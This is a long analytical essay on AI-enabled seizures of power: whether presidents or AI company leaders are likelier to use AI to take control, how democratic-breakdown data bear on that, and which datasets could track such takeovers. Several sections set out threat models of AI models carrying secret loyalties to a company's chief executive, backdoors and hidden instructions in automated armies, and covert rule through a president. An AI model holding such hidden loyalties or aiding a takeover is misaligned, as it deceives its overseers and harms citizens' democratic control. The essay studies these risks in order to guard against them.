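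It is also unclear how many company leaders would want to seize power. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* assumes a power-hungry chief executive and leaves readers to decide how plausible that is. Davidson thinks company leaders are quite likely to use AI to increase their influence gradually. His example is Elon Musk, who he says has altered the prompts of the chatbot Grok to promote political views Musk likes. Davidson is much less sure that an executive would go as far as creating a secret loyalty.

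When Filan asked for a number, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent and called the figure "very made up". He reached it by supposing two uncertain steps at 40 percent each, which gives 16 percent, and then wondered whether to add the company and presidential routes together. Two independent routes at 10 percent each would give a combined chance of 19 percent. Davidson's estimate does not show which route is more likely.

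### Whether a government could stop a company

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone making this argument must both show that a few organizations have gained a lot of power and explain why the available means of correction would fail. The main check on an AI company is the state, which can license the company, inspect its data centers, cut off its chips or take it over, and can use police and soldiers to enforce its decisions.

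Governments still have considerable power over AI companies. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, and that a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that private companies make many of the most consequential decisions about advanced AI, but that US export controls show a state can still restrict the computing power needed to develop it. Fortune reported in June 2026 that continued hostility from the Trump administration could significantly hinder Anthropic's work on advanced models. Davidson also thinks companies would have little bargaining power if the executive demanded AI without safeguards.

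But a government has to use these powers in time, and policy can change quickly. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the Trump administration declined to enforce its predecessor's AI Diffusion Rule, though it kept and adapted controls on advanced chips. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few, so a dangerous model is much easier to stop before it exists. He thinks companies' influence over governments is reversible, but that a society's dependence on AI would be difficult to undo. He is writing about restraining AI development rather than preventing coups, but a government that cannot find the chips would also struggle to find a secret weapons program.

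Licensing would help only if safety tests could detect a model's secret loyalty to the company's own chief executive. Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that fail safety tests, as they can with aircraft. Anthropic's proposal limits this power to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It doesn't list secret loyalty, though a test for loss of control might reveal it. Even this proposal is contentious. The investor David Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers.

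The state's advantage in visible force is a stronger objection to the drone scenario than to the Reeves scenario. Factories and robots on the scale that Forethought describes would be hard to hide, and a government could act before they produced an army. But if it waited until the company was very powerful, trying to break it up might provoke the coup, as happens in that scenario. In the Reeves scenario, Reeves does not build an army because the government deploys one for him.

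Seizing a company would not necessarily remove the danger. Project Prometheus is a government project, and Forethought's executive-coup scenario also begins with the state taking control of AI development. In both cases, exclusive access passes to a different holder. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed central project could be safer than the present lack of rules, but he would prefer several regulated companies. Two companies could check each other's models for secret loyalties, or one could supply the software that runs a robot and the other the software that can shut it down.

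### When a leader and a company need each other

A president has legal authority and command of the armed forces, while an AI company has the strongest AI and the people who understand it. The company could give the president systems that lack the usual safeguards in return for contracts, lenient regulation or restrictions on its competitors.

Some of this cooperation might be legal. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent imagined the three largest AI companies amassing a critical quantity of data and selling it to a government, which used it for surveillance. If that government's leader later closed the legislature, it would be a self-coup with the companies as accomplices, much as the army was Fujimori's accomplice. Leader-exit data would not record it, because the leader would stay in office.

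Such an alliance might not last, because the president could not be sure that the machines would obey him rather than the company, and the company could not be sure that he would leave it alone once he had them. Helmke blames this kind of distrust for failed bargains between presidents and legislatures. If the company later removed the president, exit data would include that second seizure but not the first.

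A company could also rule through a leader who stays in office. A president might rely on an AI for briefings, legal opinions and draft decrees without knowing that it was loyal to the company's chief executive. He might then sign whatever the executive wanted, believing the decisions were his own. If applied strictly, the Archigos rule that put Trujillo on the list would list the chief executive instead of the president. But Trujillo's control of the country was well known, and this arrangement would work only while it stayed secret. During that time, the data would show an elected president serving an ordinary term.

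The arrangement would not count as a self-coup, an overstay or an incumbent takeover either, because the president has not attacked another branch of government, may leave on time and has less power than before. If investigators uncovered it, coders would have to decide when the president had stopped ruling, and the best evidence might be in the company's training records.

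## What evidence bears on who is likelier to seize power

Since 1990, incumbents have caused about two thirds of democratic breakdowns on two standard measures of democracy, and coups have caused nearly all the rest. That favours the view that AI will mostly help people already in office. But in those years no company had a way to replace soldiers and officials, so the figure may be weak evidence of how likely company leaders are to seize power.

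### Incumbents' share of democratic breakdowns

In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) compared how democracies ended under three definitions of democracy. The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy requires competitive elections in which virtually all adults can vote. Polity requires a score of at least 6. The third requires a Free rating from Freedom House, which measures freedom rather than democracy. The Lexical Index has its own classification of breakdowns. For the other two definitions, Treisman sorted 195 cases into coups, civil wars, invasions and transformations by an elected incumbent.

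These are the shares caused by incumbents:

| Definition of democracy | Whole record | Since 1946 | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical Index | 39% | 44% (41 of 94) | 65% (30 of 46) |
| Polity score of 6 or more | 49% | About half | About two thirds |
| Freedom House rating of Free | 76% (from 1972) | No data before 1972 | About 85% |

The first column gives Treisman's own totals. The other two are derived from the cases in his appendix, whose coverage ends between 2018 and 2020.

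Treisman thinks incumbents' share of democratic breakdowns has grown because coups became much rarer, and he thinks incumbents are not destroying democracies at an unusual rate by historical standards. The Lexical Index supports him for the 1930s, since it records nine incumbents ending democracy in their countries between 1933 and 1936, when there were far fewer democracies. But the rate has risen since the Cold War. Between 1946 and 1989, coups ended about eight democracies a decade and incumbents ended about 2.5. After 1989, coups ended about five a decade and incumbents about ten. The number of democracies also grew, so the risk to each one from incumbents rose less than fourfold.

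The Freedom House figure is probably too high. Treisman's scheme has no category for a country that becomes less free without a coup, a war or a power grab, so such cases tend to be counted as power grabs by the incumbent. Venezuela's 1992 downgrade is counted this way, although soldiers tried twice that year to overthrow the president. So is Mexico's 2010 downgrade, which came when drug gangs were killing mayors and journalists. Svolik classified only 45 percent of downgrades as executive takeovers, using a broader list that includes falls from Partly Free to Not Free.

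Under a stricter definition, coups can account for more breakdowns than incumbents do. In the longer record that Svolik used to study consolidation, which ends in 2008, coups caused 61 percent of breakdowns and incumbents 30 percent. Much of the difference from the recent figures arises because that record includes the decades when coups were most common.

Some events could be classed either as incumbent takeovers or as coups. In 1951 Panama's president, Arnulfo Arias, abolished the constitution, dissolved the assembly and suspended Supreme Court judges, and the National Guard then removed him. Treisman blames Arias because he acted first. The Lexical Index attributes the breakdowns in Brazil in 1964 and Niger in 1996 to incumbents, although soldiers overthrew both countries' presidents. It also lists Uganda in 1966 as a coup, although the prime minister, Milton Obote, suspended the constitution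 and made himself president. Recoding all three would change the total attributed to incumbents since 1946 only from 41 to 40, so errors of this kind matter less than the choice of definition.

Gradual takeovers pose a bigger problem. Lührmann and Lindberg (2018) argue in *Keeping the Democratic Façade* that studies of complete breakdowns are biased toward sudden events. Such studies miss democracies that decline without collapsing and autocracies that lose what little competition they had. Hungary is on Treisman's Freedom House list but not on the other two. Counting partial declines would probably raise incumbents' share, because a successful coup rarely leaves a democracy partly intact.

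These figures cover only democracies. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) also covers dictatorships, with data on more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and colonies between 1789 and 2016. It defines a regime as the rules essential for choosing leaders and keeping them in power. In this dataset, self-coups ended fewer regimes than military coups, uprisings or foreign interventions did. The most common ending was a different kind of change guided by the incumbent, but that category does not measure power grabs because it includes colonies gaining self-rule and monarchies becoming republics. A dictator who closes a powerless legislature may also leave the real rules unchanged, in which case the regime has not ended. Incumbents' large share is therefore a finding about democracies, mainly in recent decades.

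Newer data could lower incumbents' share of democratic breakdowns. Africa had eleven coups between 2020 and 2025, nearly all too late for Treisman's lists. If most of them ended democracies, the share would fall, but some, such as Gabon's in 2023, removed undemocratic rulers. Counting failed attempts as well could raise the share. Castillo and Yoon did not end democracy in their countries, so a list of breakdowns would omit them, and most of the self-coups that Pion-Berlin and colleagues found in presidential democracies also failed.

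### Whether the record transfers to AI

One reason to expect the pattern to continue is unrelated to technology. Lührmann and Lindberg suggest that sudden seizures became rarer partly because they provoke opposition. Openly stolen elections have set off mass protests, and foreign governments often make aid conditional on multiparty elections. An incumbent can avoid much of this opposition by continuing to hold elections while harassing the press and weakening the electoral commission. A company director who took over a government with drones could not disguise the seizure this way. But a director who controlled the army and most of the economy might not need foreign aid or public approval.

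Patterns of regime change have shifted often, even without advanced AI, so the last thirty years are a weak guide to the next thirty. Djuve and colleagues found that each way of ending a regime came in waves. Coups, for example, were common in the 1840s and 1850s, the 1930s, and the 1960s and 1970s. The links between regime breakdown and its suspected causes, such as low income and weak growth, were also clearer in some periods than in others.

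Even a reliable base rate would not settle who is likelier to seize power, because AI may help one side much more than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that incumbents and outsiders each carry out five seizures of power a decade, and that AI doubles the incumbents' rate and multiplies the outsiders' by six. Incumbents would then carry out ten seizures a decade and outsiders thirty. The incumbents' share would fall from half to a quarter even though they seized power twice as often, so a falling share would not be a good reason to stop worrying about incumbents.

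More generally, if incumbents start with a share *s*, and AI multiplies their rate by *a* and the outsiders' rate by *b*, the new share is

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Incumbents' starting share is 65 percent on the Lexical Index since 1990 and about 85 percent on the Freedom House figure. With the same invented boosts of 2 for incumbents and 6 for outsiders, those shares fall to 38 and 65 percent. The choice of definition can therefore change which side looks more dangerous, even when everyone agrees about AI's effects. For outsiders to overtake incumbents, AI would have to help them about twice as much as it helps incumbents on the first figure, and nearly six times as much on the second.

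The formula has a flaw when applied to company leaders. The outsiders in the historical record are mostly soldiers, and AI might help soldiers and company leaders by very different amounts. It might even hurt soldiers, if better surveillance exposed their plots. Company leaders also start from a rate of roughly zero, so multiplying it, even by six, still gives roughly zero. Their seizures would have to be counted separately and added to the total. Take 100 past breakdowns, 65 by incumbents and 35 by coups. If AI doubled the first number and left the second alone, company leaders would need to add more than 165 seizures to account for most of the new total. Even with far fewer, they could still matter greatly, because one successful seizure in the country with the strongest AI could matter more than dozens elsewhere. A share of cases misses this because it gives every country equal weight.

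Nobody can measure *a* and *b* yet, because there is no set of AI-enabled power grabs to study, but earlier evidence would still help. If auditors found a secret loyalty in a model that government departments already used, the estimate for company leaders should rise sharply. If tests showed that military systems follow a president's illegal orders as readily as lawful ones, the estimate for incumbents should rise. Davidson's rough figure for the United States does not separate heads of state, officers and company leaders. Forecasts would be more useful if they gave a probability for each.

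### Who controls the means in 2026

Companies have better access to the technology than presidents do, and they decide who else may use it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A president who wants similar access has to buy it, negotiate for it or take it.

The formal limits on companies are still fairly weak, since the state transparency laws rely largely on self-reporting. The US government has more informal power over them, because it is a large customer and can make it harder for a supplier it dislikes to do business.

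A dispute over military use of Anthropic's models tested that power in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label it a supply-chain risk, a step normally aimed at firms with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Anthropic sued.

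Both sides of the argument can use this case. Anthropic could refuse the commander-in-chief, which few officials can do and keep their jobs. But its refusal could not stop the government from going to a competitor, and the punishment may have made other companies more accommodating. On balance, the case supports the view that incumbents are likelier to seize power, because the dispute was over what the government could do with AI, and no company was trying to use the army for its own ends.

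There would be stronger evidence that incumbents are likelier to seize power if a government forced a company to hand over its best model without safeguards, or put a loyal official in charge of who could use it. The evidence would favor companies as the likelier threat if an army came to depend on a single supplier that it could not replace within months, especially if the supplier changed the terms during a crisis. A law that gave outside inspectors access to unreleased models would reduce the danger from companies, but would reduce the danger from presidents only if the inspectors did not answer to the president.

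Neither side has a large force of machines that can replace people. Most US federal employees already use AI at work, but in May O'Keefe and colleagues did not think it had transformed the executive branch. The small teams that run systems such as Project Maven can also still refuse orders.

Seizing a government still takes people's cooperation. That favours incumbents in the short run, because officials and soldiers are used to obeying a president but not a company director. The advantage would shrink as machines took over their jobs, and it would then matter a great deal who had trained the machines and who could update them.

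### Established democracies with leading AI companies

The danger from company leaders is concentrated in the few countries where the leading AI companies are based, above all the United States. The historical record offers little evidence about this danger, because none of the 30 breakdowns on the Lexical Index that incumbents have caused since 1990 happened in those countries. They happened in places such as Belarus, Niger, Nicaragua and Turkey.

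Treisman estimates that democracy in the United States is very safe. He used survival models to estimate each democracy's annual risk of breakdown, and found that democracies with high incomes and long democratic histories were more likely to survive. For a country with America's income and history, the estimated risk was far lower than in any democracy that has failed. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), the published version of the paper, reached the same conclusion.

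The V-Dem Institute, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg that rates democracy worldwide, is much more worried. Its 2026 report describes American democracy as deteriorating at unprecedented speed. Six of the ten countries it newly classes as moving toward autocracy are in Europe and North America, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Treisman's estimate depends on facts about a country that change slowly, so a president's conduct in office barely affects it. V-Dem's researchers look at recent changes, and a highly democratic country can deteriorate quickly and still be a democracy. Treisman's low estimate may also reflect safety from coups more than safety from power grabs by presidents, since Svolik found that age protects democracies from coups but not clearly from such power grabs.

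If the risk of a coup falls as a democracy ages but the risk of an incumbent takeover does not, incumbents account for a growing share of the total risk. Svolik puts the annual risk of a coup at 1 in 33 for a new democracy and 1 in 200 for an established one. Suppose, with a figure invented for illustration, that the annual risk of an incumbent takeover is 1 in 100 at any age. Incumbents would then account for about 25 percent of the total risk in the new democracy and 67 percent in the established one, although the established one is much safer overall. Leaving aside the effects of AI, the president of a rich, old democracy is probably likelier to seize power than its generals are.

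Ratings of the United States are disputed, so a falling score is not decisive evidence. Polity's researchers lowered the American score from 10 to 8 for 2016 and to 5 by 2020, below their threshold for a democracy. They rated the limits on the American president as weaker than those on Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe's longtime dictator. Treisman objects that they had kept the top rating for executive constraints through the anti-communist purges of 1947 to 1956, when the government screened five million federal workers and dismissed about 2,700, and another 12,000 resigned. He thinks the researchers reacted more to Trump's rhetoric than to any change in the system, and he reads the aftermath of the 2020 election as a sign that the checks worked.

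His argument about consistency is good, but it concerns Trump's first term. Specific events would be better evidence than either index. If a president ignored a final court ruling and officials went along with it, the danger from incumbents would be much higher than Treisman's model implies. If courts and Congress could enforce limits on how the executive uses AI, the president's advantage would be smaller, and company leaders would account for more of the remaining risk.

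### One-party states

China's ruling party has far more control over company leaders than an American president does. In 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them. Ma largely disappeared from public life for months. An AI executive in Beijing would have good reason to doubt that a secret loyalty could survive such scrutiny.

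In a country without democracy, the likelier contest is inside the regime, among the leader, other senior party figures and the generals. Statistics on democratic breakdown do not cover such contests, and Djuve and colleagues' definition of a regime is more useful. Where formal rules mean little, they identify a regime partly by the group of people who choose the leader and keep him in power. AI that let a leader do without that group would therefore amount to a change of regime, even if the party, the constitution and the leader stayed the same.

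In one-party states, the main evidence is who can give orders to automated forces and surveillance systems. If one person can do so alone, this strengthens the leader and anyone who takes over the leader's account or impersonates him. If several senior figures must approve each order, the party keeps some of its power over the leader. Outsiders may never learn which arrangement applies, so estimates for these states should stay vague.

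### States that buy AI from abroad

Most countries will buy their AI from foreign companies, including many of the countries where a seizure of power is most likely. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes with a mixture of democratic and autocratic features are more likely to end than full democracies or full autocracies, both through coups and through changes guided by incumbents.

A state that buys its AI usually has no local AI company strong enough to threaten its government. The main domestic contenders for power are therefore the president and the army, as in the past, so the historical record should apply better there than in the United States. AI could help either contender, since a president could use a purchased surveillance system against protesters and plotters, and an officer who controls the drones could use them against the president.

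Importing AI also adds foreign actors to those who could seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists political subversion, backdoors, hidden instructions from insiders and cyberattacks as ways to take over the systems that run an automated army. It notes that a cyberattack could be especially attractive to an enemy because the attacker would gain control of the weapons instead of just disabling them. A supplier or its home government might not need to attack if it already controlled the systems' updates.

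A foreign company could restrain an ambitious president by refusing to support systems used against a legislature, and its government could order it to withdraw that support. But if that government preferred a friendly autocrat to an uncertain election, as the United States largely did with Fujimori within weeks of April 1992, the company's continued support could protect the president.

A government's contracts with its AI suppliers would show whether its president or someone abroad is likelier to seize power. A president who runs the models on the country's own computers, with no outside control over updates, has the most freedom to misuse them. Freely downloadable models already make this possible for office work and surveillance, but not for a whole army. If suppliers keep control, the danger shifts from the president toward foreign companies and governments. If one of them seized power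 this way, it might look like an ordinary domestic coup until somebody examined the software.

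## Which datasets could track incumbent power grabs

Researchers will need a dataset that records both new attempts and facts such as who supplied the government's software to find out whether AI is helping incumbents seize power. No existing dataset records both. Several are close enough to build on, but they differ in what each entry describes, what triggers an entry, which years they cover, how soon they add new events, and whether they include failed attempts.

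### Yearly scores for the limits on a leader

The V-Dem Institute's data cover most of the world's countries, many of them from 1789. V-Dem adds the previous year's data each March, so the 2026 release ends with 2025. Many of its questions, such as whether a government obeys its highest court, can't be answered from documents. For these, V-Dem usually asks five or more experts on the country to choose from a ranked list of answers, then combines their choices with a statistical model.

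Two of the resulting indices measure limits on the executive, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The judicial index covers whether the executive respects the constitution and complies with court rulings, and how independent judges are. The legislative index covers whether legislators and other oversight bodies question and investigate the executive, and whether opposition parties can take part. Experts do not answer the legislative questions for periods when a country has no legislature, so the legislative index can have a gap just after a president closes the legislature.

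The older Polity series dates changes to the day. The Center for Systemic Peace's file places Peru's twelve-point fall between 5 and 6 April 1992. The component for limits on the executive, which runs from 1 to 7, drops from 7 to 2 at the same time and rises only to 3 under the new constitution at the end of 1993. Fujimori's leader-exit record lacks this information. But the Polity entry does not name Fujimori or describe what he did, and the series' regular coverage ends in 2018.

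V-Dem also publishes Episodes of Regime Transformation, a dataset that groups yearly scores into periods of change. A decline begins when a country's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by at least 0.01 in a year. It counts as an episode only if the total fall reaches 0.10, and it ends when the score turns clearly upward or stays level for about five years.

These thresholds filter out noise, but they delay or prevent the detection of slow takeovers. If a leader's actions lower the score by 0.02 a year, the episode qualifies only in the fifth year. If they lower it by 0.009 a year, no episode begins, although the score falls by 0.09 in a decade.

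The data also record episodes by country, not by leader. One edition dates Hungary's decline from 2006, four years before Orbán returned to power, and El Salvador's from 2018, the year before Bukele took office. Assigning each episode to whoever governed when it began would therefore attribute these declines to Orbán's and Bukele's predecessors.

### How personal a dictatorship has become

Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz published an index of personalism with *How Dictatorships Work* (2018). For each year of a dictatorship from 1946 to 2010, their coders answered eight questions. Four concern the armed forces and security services: whether the dictator personally controls the security services, has created armed units loyal to himself, promotes officers for loyalty, and imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial. The other four ask whether he decides who gets high office,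 founded the ruling party, chooses its leadership, and has reduced that leadership to approving his decisions.

The index can show a dictator gaining power over his own allies, which no list of coups can. It would suit a one-party state where the leader stops depending on the generals but the constitution stays the same. But it ends in 2010 and leaves out democracies, so it includes Peru only after Fujimori's self-coup, which the researchers classify as the start of a dictatorship.

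### Dated events

The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset comes from a network of universities whose students write and code country case studies. It records dated events, mostly since 2000, and sorts them into precursors of erosion, symptoms of it, and acts of resistance. The last category is unusual and valuable, because most datasets have no category for refusals like those that stopped Serrano. Its weakness is that event counts depend partly on how much journalists and students write about a country, so a government that silences the press may appear to commit fewer violations.

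Among the lists of coups, the Cline Center's has the best combination of scope and speed. It has a category for self-coups, includes failed attempts and conspiracies, and requires at least two sources for each event. The wait for a new release after a power grab has varied widely. One release came eight days after Castillo acted on 7 December 2022, but the one that added six more events from that year came after 11 weeks. The next release after Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024 came eight weeks later, while the first after Saied suspended Tunisia's parliament in July 2021 took almost 17 months. Since 2023 the Cline Center has published a release every January or February.

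Early entries often need correcting. In February 2026 the Cline Center took a week to remove a mistaken "conspiracy" label from a November 2025 event. Powell and Thyne can enter a coup attempt on the day it happens, but in August 2026 they warned of "substantial revisions" in the following weeks. Both projects keep their old versions, so researchers can check whether a result depends on a later correction.

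*Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018* (Marshall and Marshall 2019) records some failed power grabs in a less obvious place. Its list of auto-coups requires a collapse in democracy, but some failed attempts appear in a separate list of leaders who resigned under pressure. Those leaders include Arnulfo Arias of Panama in 1951 and Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, who lost power in October 2014 while trying to abolish his term limit.

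The same list includes King Gyanendra of Nepal, who took executive power in steps between 2002 and 2005. Marshall and Marshall have no auto-coup entry for those steps and mention them only under April 2006, when protests forced him to give the power back. A researcher looking for failed seizures would have to read the descriptions, because the yearly data file marks all three cases only as resignations. A later edition, the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coups d'Etat 1946-2021*, adds three years.

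### Leaders since 1789

Chatterton and colleagues, based at the universities of Stockholm, Gothenburg, Lund and Oslo and at three American universities, compiled leader survival data that go back to 1789 and include rulers of cities, colonies and empires as well as countries. The February 2025 codebook lists 46 variables for each leader. Many have a companion field where the coder can mark the answer as highly uncertain.

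These data could capture some power grabs that Archigos misses, because a leader gets a new row when their type of office changes. Coders distinguish a president elected for a fixed period from a ruler for life whom no constitutional procedure can remove. François Duvalier should therefore get a second row in 1964, when he became Haiti's president for life. One exit code covers leaders who move to another type of office "by irregular procedures".

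The codebook contradicts itself here. According to a note below the exit codes, coders should enter "other regular exit", the code also used for term limits and electoral defeats, whenever a leader gets a new row because the office changed. Coders who follow the note will record Duvalier's step as if it were an ordinary departure.

Fujimori would not get a second row in any case, because he was a president elected for fixed terms both before and after April 1992. Saied might get one, because Chatterton and colleagues distinguish a head of state who is one of several real leaders from one who rules alone, and Saied arguably moved from the first position to the second. But they also tell coders to judge how an office usually works and to ignore the strength of whoever holds it, which could delay the change in coding until Tunisia's new constitution of 2022.

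Linking these rows to other datasets will take some work because the codes that identify individual leaders are unfinished. Archigos stops in 2015, so for later spells Zhu's *Leadership Transitions and Survival* used the Political Leaders' Affiliation Database, which covers 1989 to 2023.

### How the datasets compare

| Dataset | One entry describes | Trigger | Years | Delay | Failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
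| Archigos | A leader's spell | Change of leader | 1875–2015 | No recent updates | Only if the leader falls |
| Chatterton and colleagues | A leader's spell in one type of office | Change of leader or office | From 1789 | Irregular | Only if the leader falls |
| Powell and Thyne | A coup attempt | Attempt to unseat the executive | 1950–2026 | Days | Yes, but not incumbents' own attempts |
| Marshall and Marshall | An auto-coup | Executive imposes autocracy | 1946–2018, later 2021 | Years | Some, as resignations |
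| Cline Center | A coup, attempt or conspiracy | Irregular bid for power, including by the incumbent | 1945–early 2026 | Weeks to over a year | Yes |
| Goldsmith | A self-coup | Rapid, illegal power grab by a leader | 1950–2022 | Published once | Apparently |
| Zhu | An attempted overstay | Step to stay past the original limit | 1945–2023 | Published once | Yes |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | A takeover event | Significant cut in constraints | 1918–2019 | Published once | No |
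| V-Dem scores | A country's year | None, every year has a score | 1789–2025 | 3 to 15 months | Only if scores move |
| V-Dem episodes | A period of decline | Total fall of 0.10 | 1900–2025 | Years, for slow declines | Only if scores fall enough |
| Personalism index | A dictatorship's year | None, every year has a score | 1946–2010 | No recent updates | Only if answers change |
| Erosion events | A dated event | Reported step of erosion or resistance | Mostly since 2000 | Irregular | Yes |

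The entry on whether Goldsmith includes failed self-coups is tentative. He defines self-coups by their aim, which suggests that failed attempts count. Zhu is the most precise on this point, with separate codes for leaders who failed and lost office, failed but served out their term, or succeeded.

Six cases illustrate these differences. "Other" means that the dataset records the case as something else, such as a change of leader or a lower score. "Depends" means that the coding rules leave the answer open. Most of the marks show what coders should enter if they follow the dataset's codebook.

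| Dataset | Peru 1992 | Guatemala 1993 | Hungary after 2010 | Tunisia 2021 | Peru 2022 | South Korea 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archigos | Missed | Other | Missed | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Chatterton and colleagues | Missed | Other | Missed | Depends | Other | Missed |
| Powell and Thyne | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Marshall and Marshall | Recorded | Missed or other | Missed | Depends | Outside | Outside |
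| Cline Center | Recorded | Recorded | Missed | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Goldsmith | Recorded | Recorded | Missed | Recorded | Recorded | Outside |
| Zhu | Other | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Outside |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Recorded | Missed | Recorded | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| V-Dem scores | Other | Other | Other | Other | Other | Other |
| V-Dem episodes | Other | Depends | Other | Other | Depends | Depends |
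| Personalism index | Other | Depends | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Erosion events | Outside | Outside | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Depends |

No dataset records all six as power grabs. The Cline Center's definition covers the five sudden attempts, and its annual updates make it the best source for new sudden attempts. It misses Hungary because Orbán's changes were gradual and mostly lawful. Baturo and Tolstrup give Orbán as an example of the takeovers they study, but their data stop in 2019. To track gradual takeovers since then, a researcher has to combine the erosion events with V-Dem's scores.

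The datasets date the same seizure differently, so combining them by country and year would count Fujimori's takeover twice, once in 1992 and once in 1993. Linking each event to the leader's time in office avoids this, because a researcher can see that the two events are steps in one takeover.

### Whether expert scores detect erosion or pessimism

V-Dem's scores are the only measure here that covers every case, but some political scientists doubt their accuracy. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) looked for a worldwide decline in indicators that need little expert judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail or kill. On average, these indicators had changed little over the previous decade, while expert scores had fallen. Little and Meng accept that democracy has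 declined in individual countries. They suggest that the experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of all the news about democracy in crisis.

V-Dem's statistical model shows why this is hard to rule out. In simplified form, expert *r* gives a country an answer above level *k* if

*z* + *e* > *τ*ᵣₖ

where *z* is the country's true condition that year, *e* is random error, and *τ*ᵣₖ is the expert's own threshold for that answer. The model estimates each expert's thresholds by comparing experts with one another, so one unusually harsh expert does little damage. But suppose that every expert becomes harsher by the same amount *δ* in the same year. Each now responds as though the country's condition were *z* − *δ*, and the model reports a decline of *δ* that never happened.

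V-Dem's defenders replied in the same journal. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues (2024) found little sign that the experts had grown more pessimistic. They also argued that supposedly objective indicators involve judgement, since someone has to choose them, and leave out much of what democracy means. In *How Little and Meng's Objective Approach Fails in Democracies*, Michael Miller (2024) argued more narrowly that the indicators separate democracies from dictatorships reasonably well but are poor at showing differences among democracies, where gradual takeovers begin.

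Election results alone are weak evidence of whether an incumbent has tilted the system. In Hungary, Orbán's government redrew the districts, packed the courts and brought much of the press under friendly control. Suppose, with invented figures, that a governing party wins two thirds of fair elections and 95 percent of tilted ones. Orbán's three victories after 2010 would then have had a 30 percent chance in fair contests and an 86 percent chance in tilted ones, so twelve years of results would favour a tilted system by only about three to one. With his 2026 defeat included, the results would be more than twice as likely if the contests were fair.

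An electoral defeat is therefore poor evidence that no takeover occurred. *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* covers 105 re-election contests held while a country was moving toward autocracy. For each, it pairs the result with measures of how visible and extensive the democratic erosion was and how strong other institutions remained. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) and ECPS's *Explaining Hungary's Paradox* both warn that a defeat does not undo the takeover.

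Little and Meng's criticism is strongest against claims about a global trend, because a small shift in every expert's standards could produce one in the scores. It is weaker against a large fall in one country's score, since general pessimism would lower its neighbours' scores too. When looking for a slow takeover, it therefore helps to compare a country with similar ones and check that dated facts support the fall. Anyone can verify that a law forces judges to retire early, for example, though deciding whether it matters still takes judgement.

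The dispute would become more serious if AI changed how governments work without changing their laws. Experts might then lower a country's scores because they had read alarming articles about AI, or keep the scores steady because the courts looked the same from outside. Nobody could check either judgment without a record of who controlled the AI systems.

### What none of them records about AI

V-Dem has some questions on digital politics, such as how much a government censors the internet and monitors social media, but none of these datasets covers the control of automated systems.

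To track who can command automated forces, coders could record the smallest number of people who can together send armed machines into action inside the country. They would need to record both the number required by law and the number required in practice, because the law may require three signatures while one officer holds all the passwords. The closest existing measure is the personalism index's question about a dictator's control of the security services, which coders could extend to machines.

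A dataset could also record who may change the AI models that officials rely on, including their training, their updates and the standing instructions they receive before each task. A minister, a contractor and a foreign supplier might each be able to change a different part. The coder should note whether anyone outside that group would find out about a change.

The number of suppliers also matters. Counting the independent suppliers that could take over an essential system within, say, 90 days is a better measure than counting contractors, because three contractors that all resell one company's model give the government only one supplier. The Pentagon, for example, had less need to compromise with Anthropic because OpenAI was available as an alternative.

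Finally, coders should record whether officials can still refuse orders. Requiring a person to approve each decision is little protection if the reviews are as hasty as those of Lavender's targets reportedly were. Coders should therefore ask which steps in using force, enforcing laws or running elections still need a person's consent, whether that person has legal protection for refusing, and whether anyone has refused. An office may have no refusals in a year because it received only lawful orders or because its staff were afraid to refuse.

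### A minimal record

The simplest design would give each leader's spell one record and attach any number of dated events to it. Zhu's dataset already has much of this structure, except that its main fields have room for only one overstay per leader. Fujimori's record, limited to the events of April 1992, would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Leader and country | Alberto Fujimori, Peru |
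| Spell in office | July 1990 to November 2000 |
| Legal limit on taking office | July 1995 |
| Date of event | 5 April 1992 |
| What happened | Closed Congress, suspended much of the constitution, began reorganizing the courts |
| Legal status | No constitutional basis; courts later convicted officials who took part |
| Limits on the executive (Polity, 1–7) | 7 before, 2 after |
| Result after seven days | Still in office, Congress closed |
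| Result after one year | Still in office, new constitution being drafted |
| Who could command automated forces | Nobody, none existed |
| Who could change a government model's instructions | Nobody, none existed |
| Independent AI suppliers | None |
| Could officials refuse? | Yes; two ministers resigned, but the army and most of the cabinet complied |
| Later events in the same spell | 1993 constitution; 1996 law allowing a third term |

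The AI fields are nearly empty for 1992, but the entry on who refused to cooperate is useful for older cases too. For Guatemala, it would list the electoral tribunal, the Constitutional Court and eventually the army. Researchers could then check whether later seizures succeed with cooperation from fewer people, as the theory of AI-enabled power grabs predicts.

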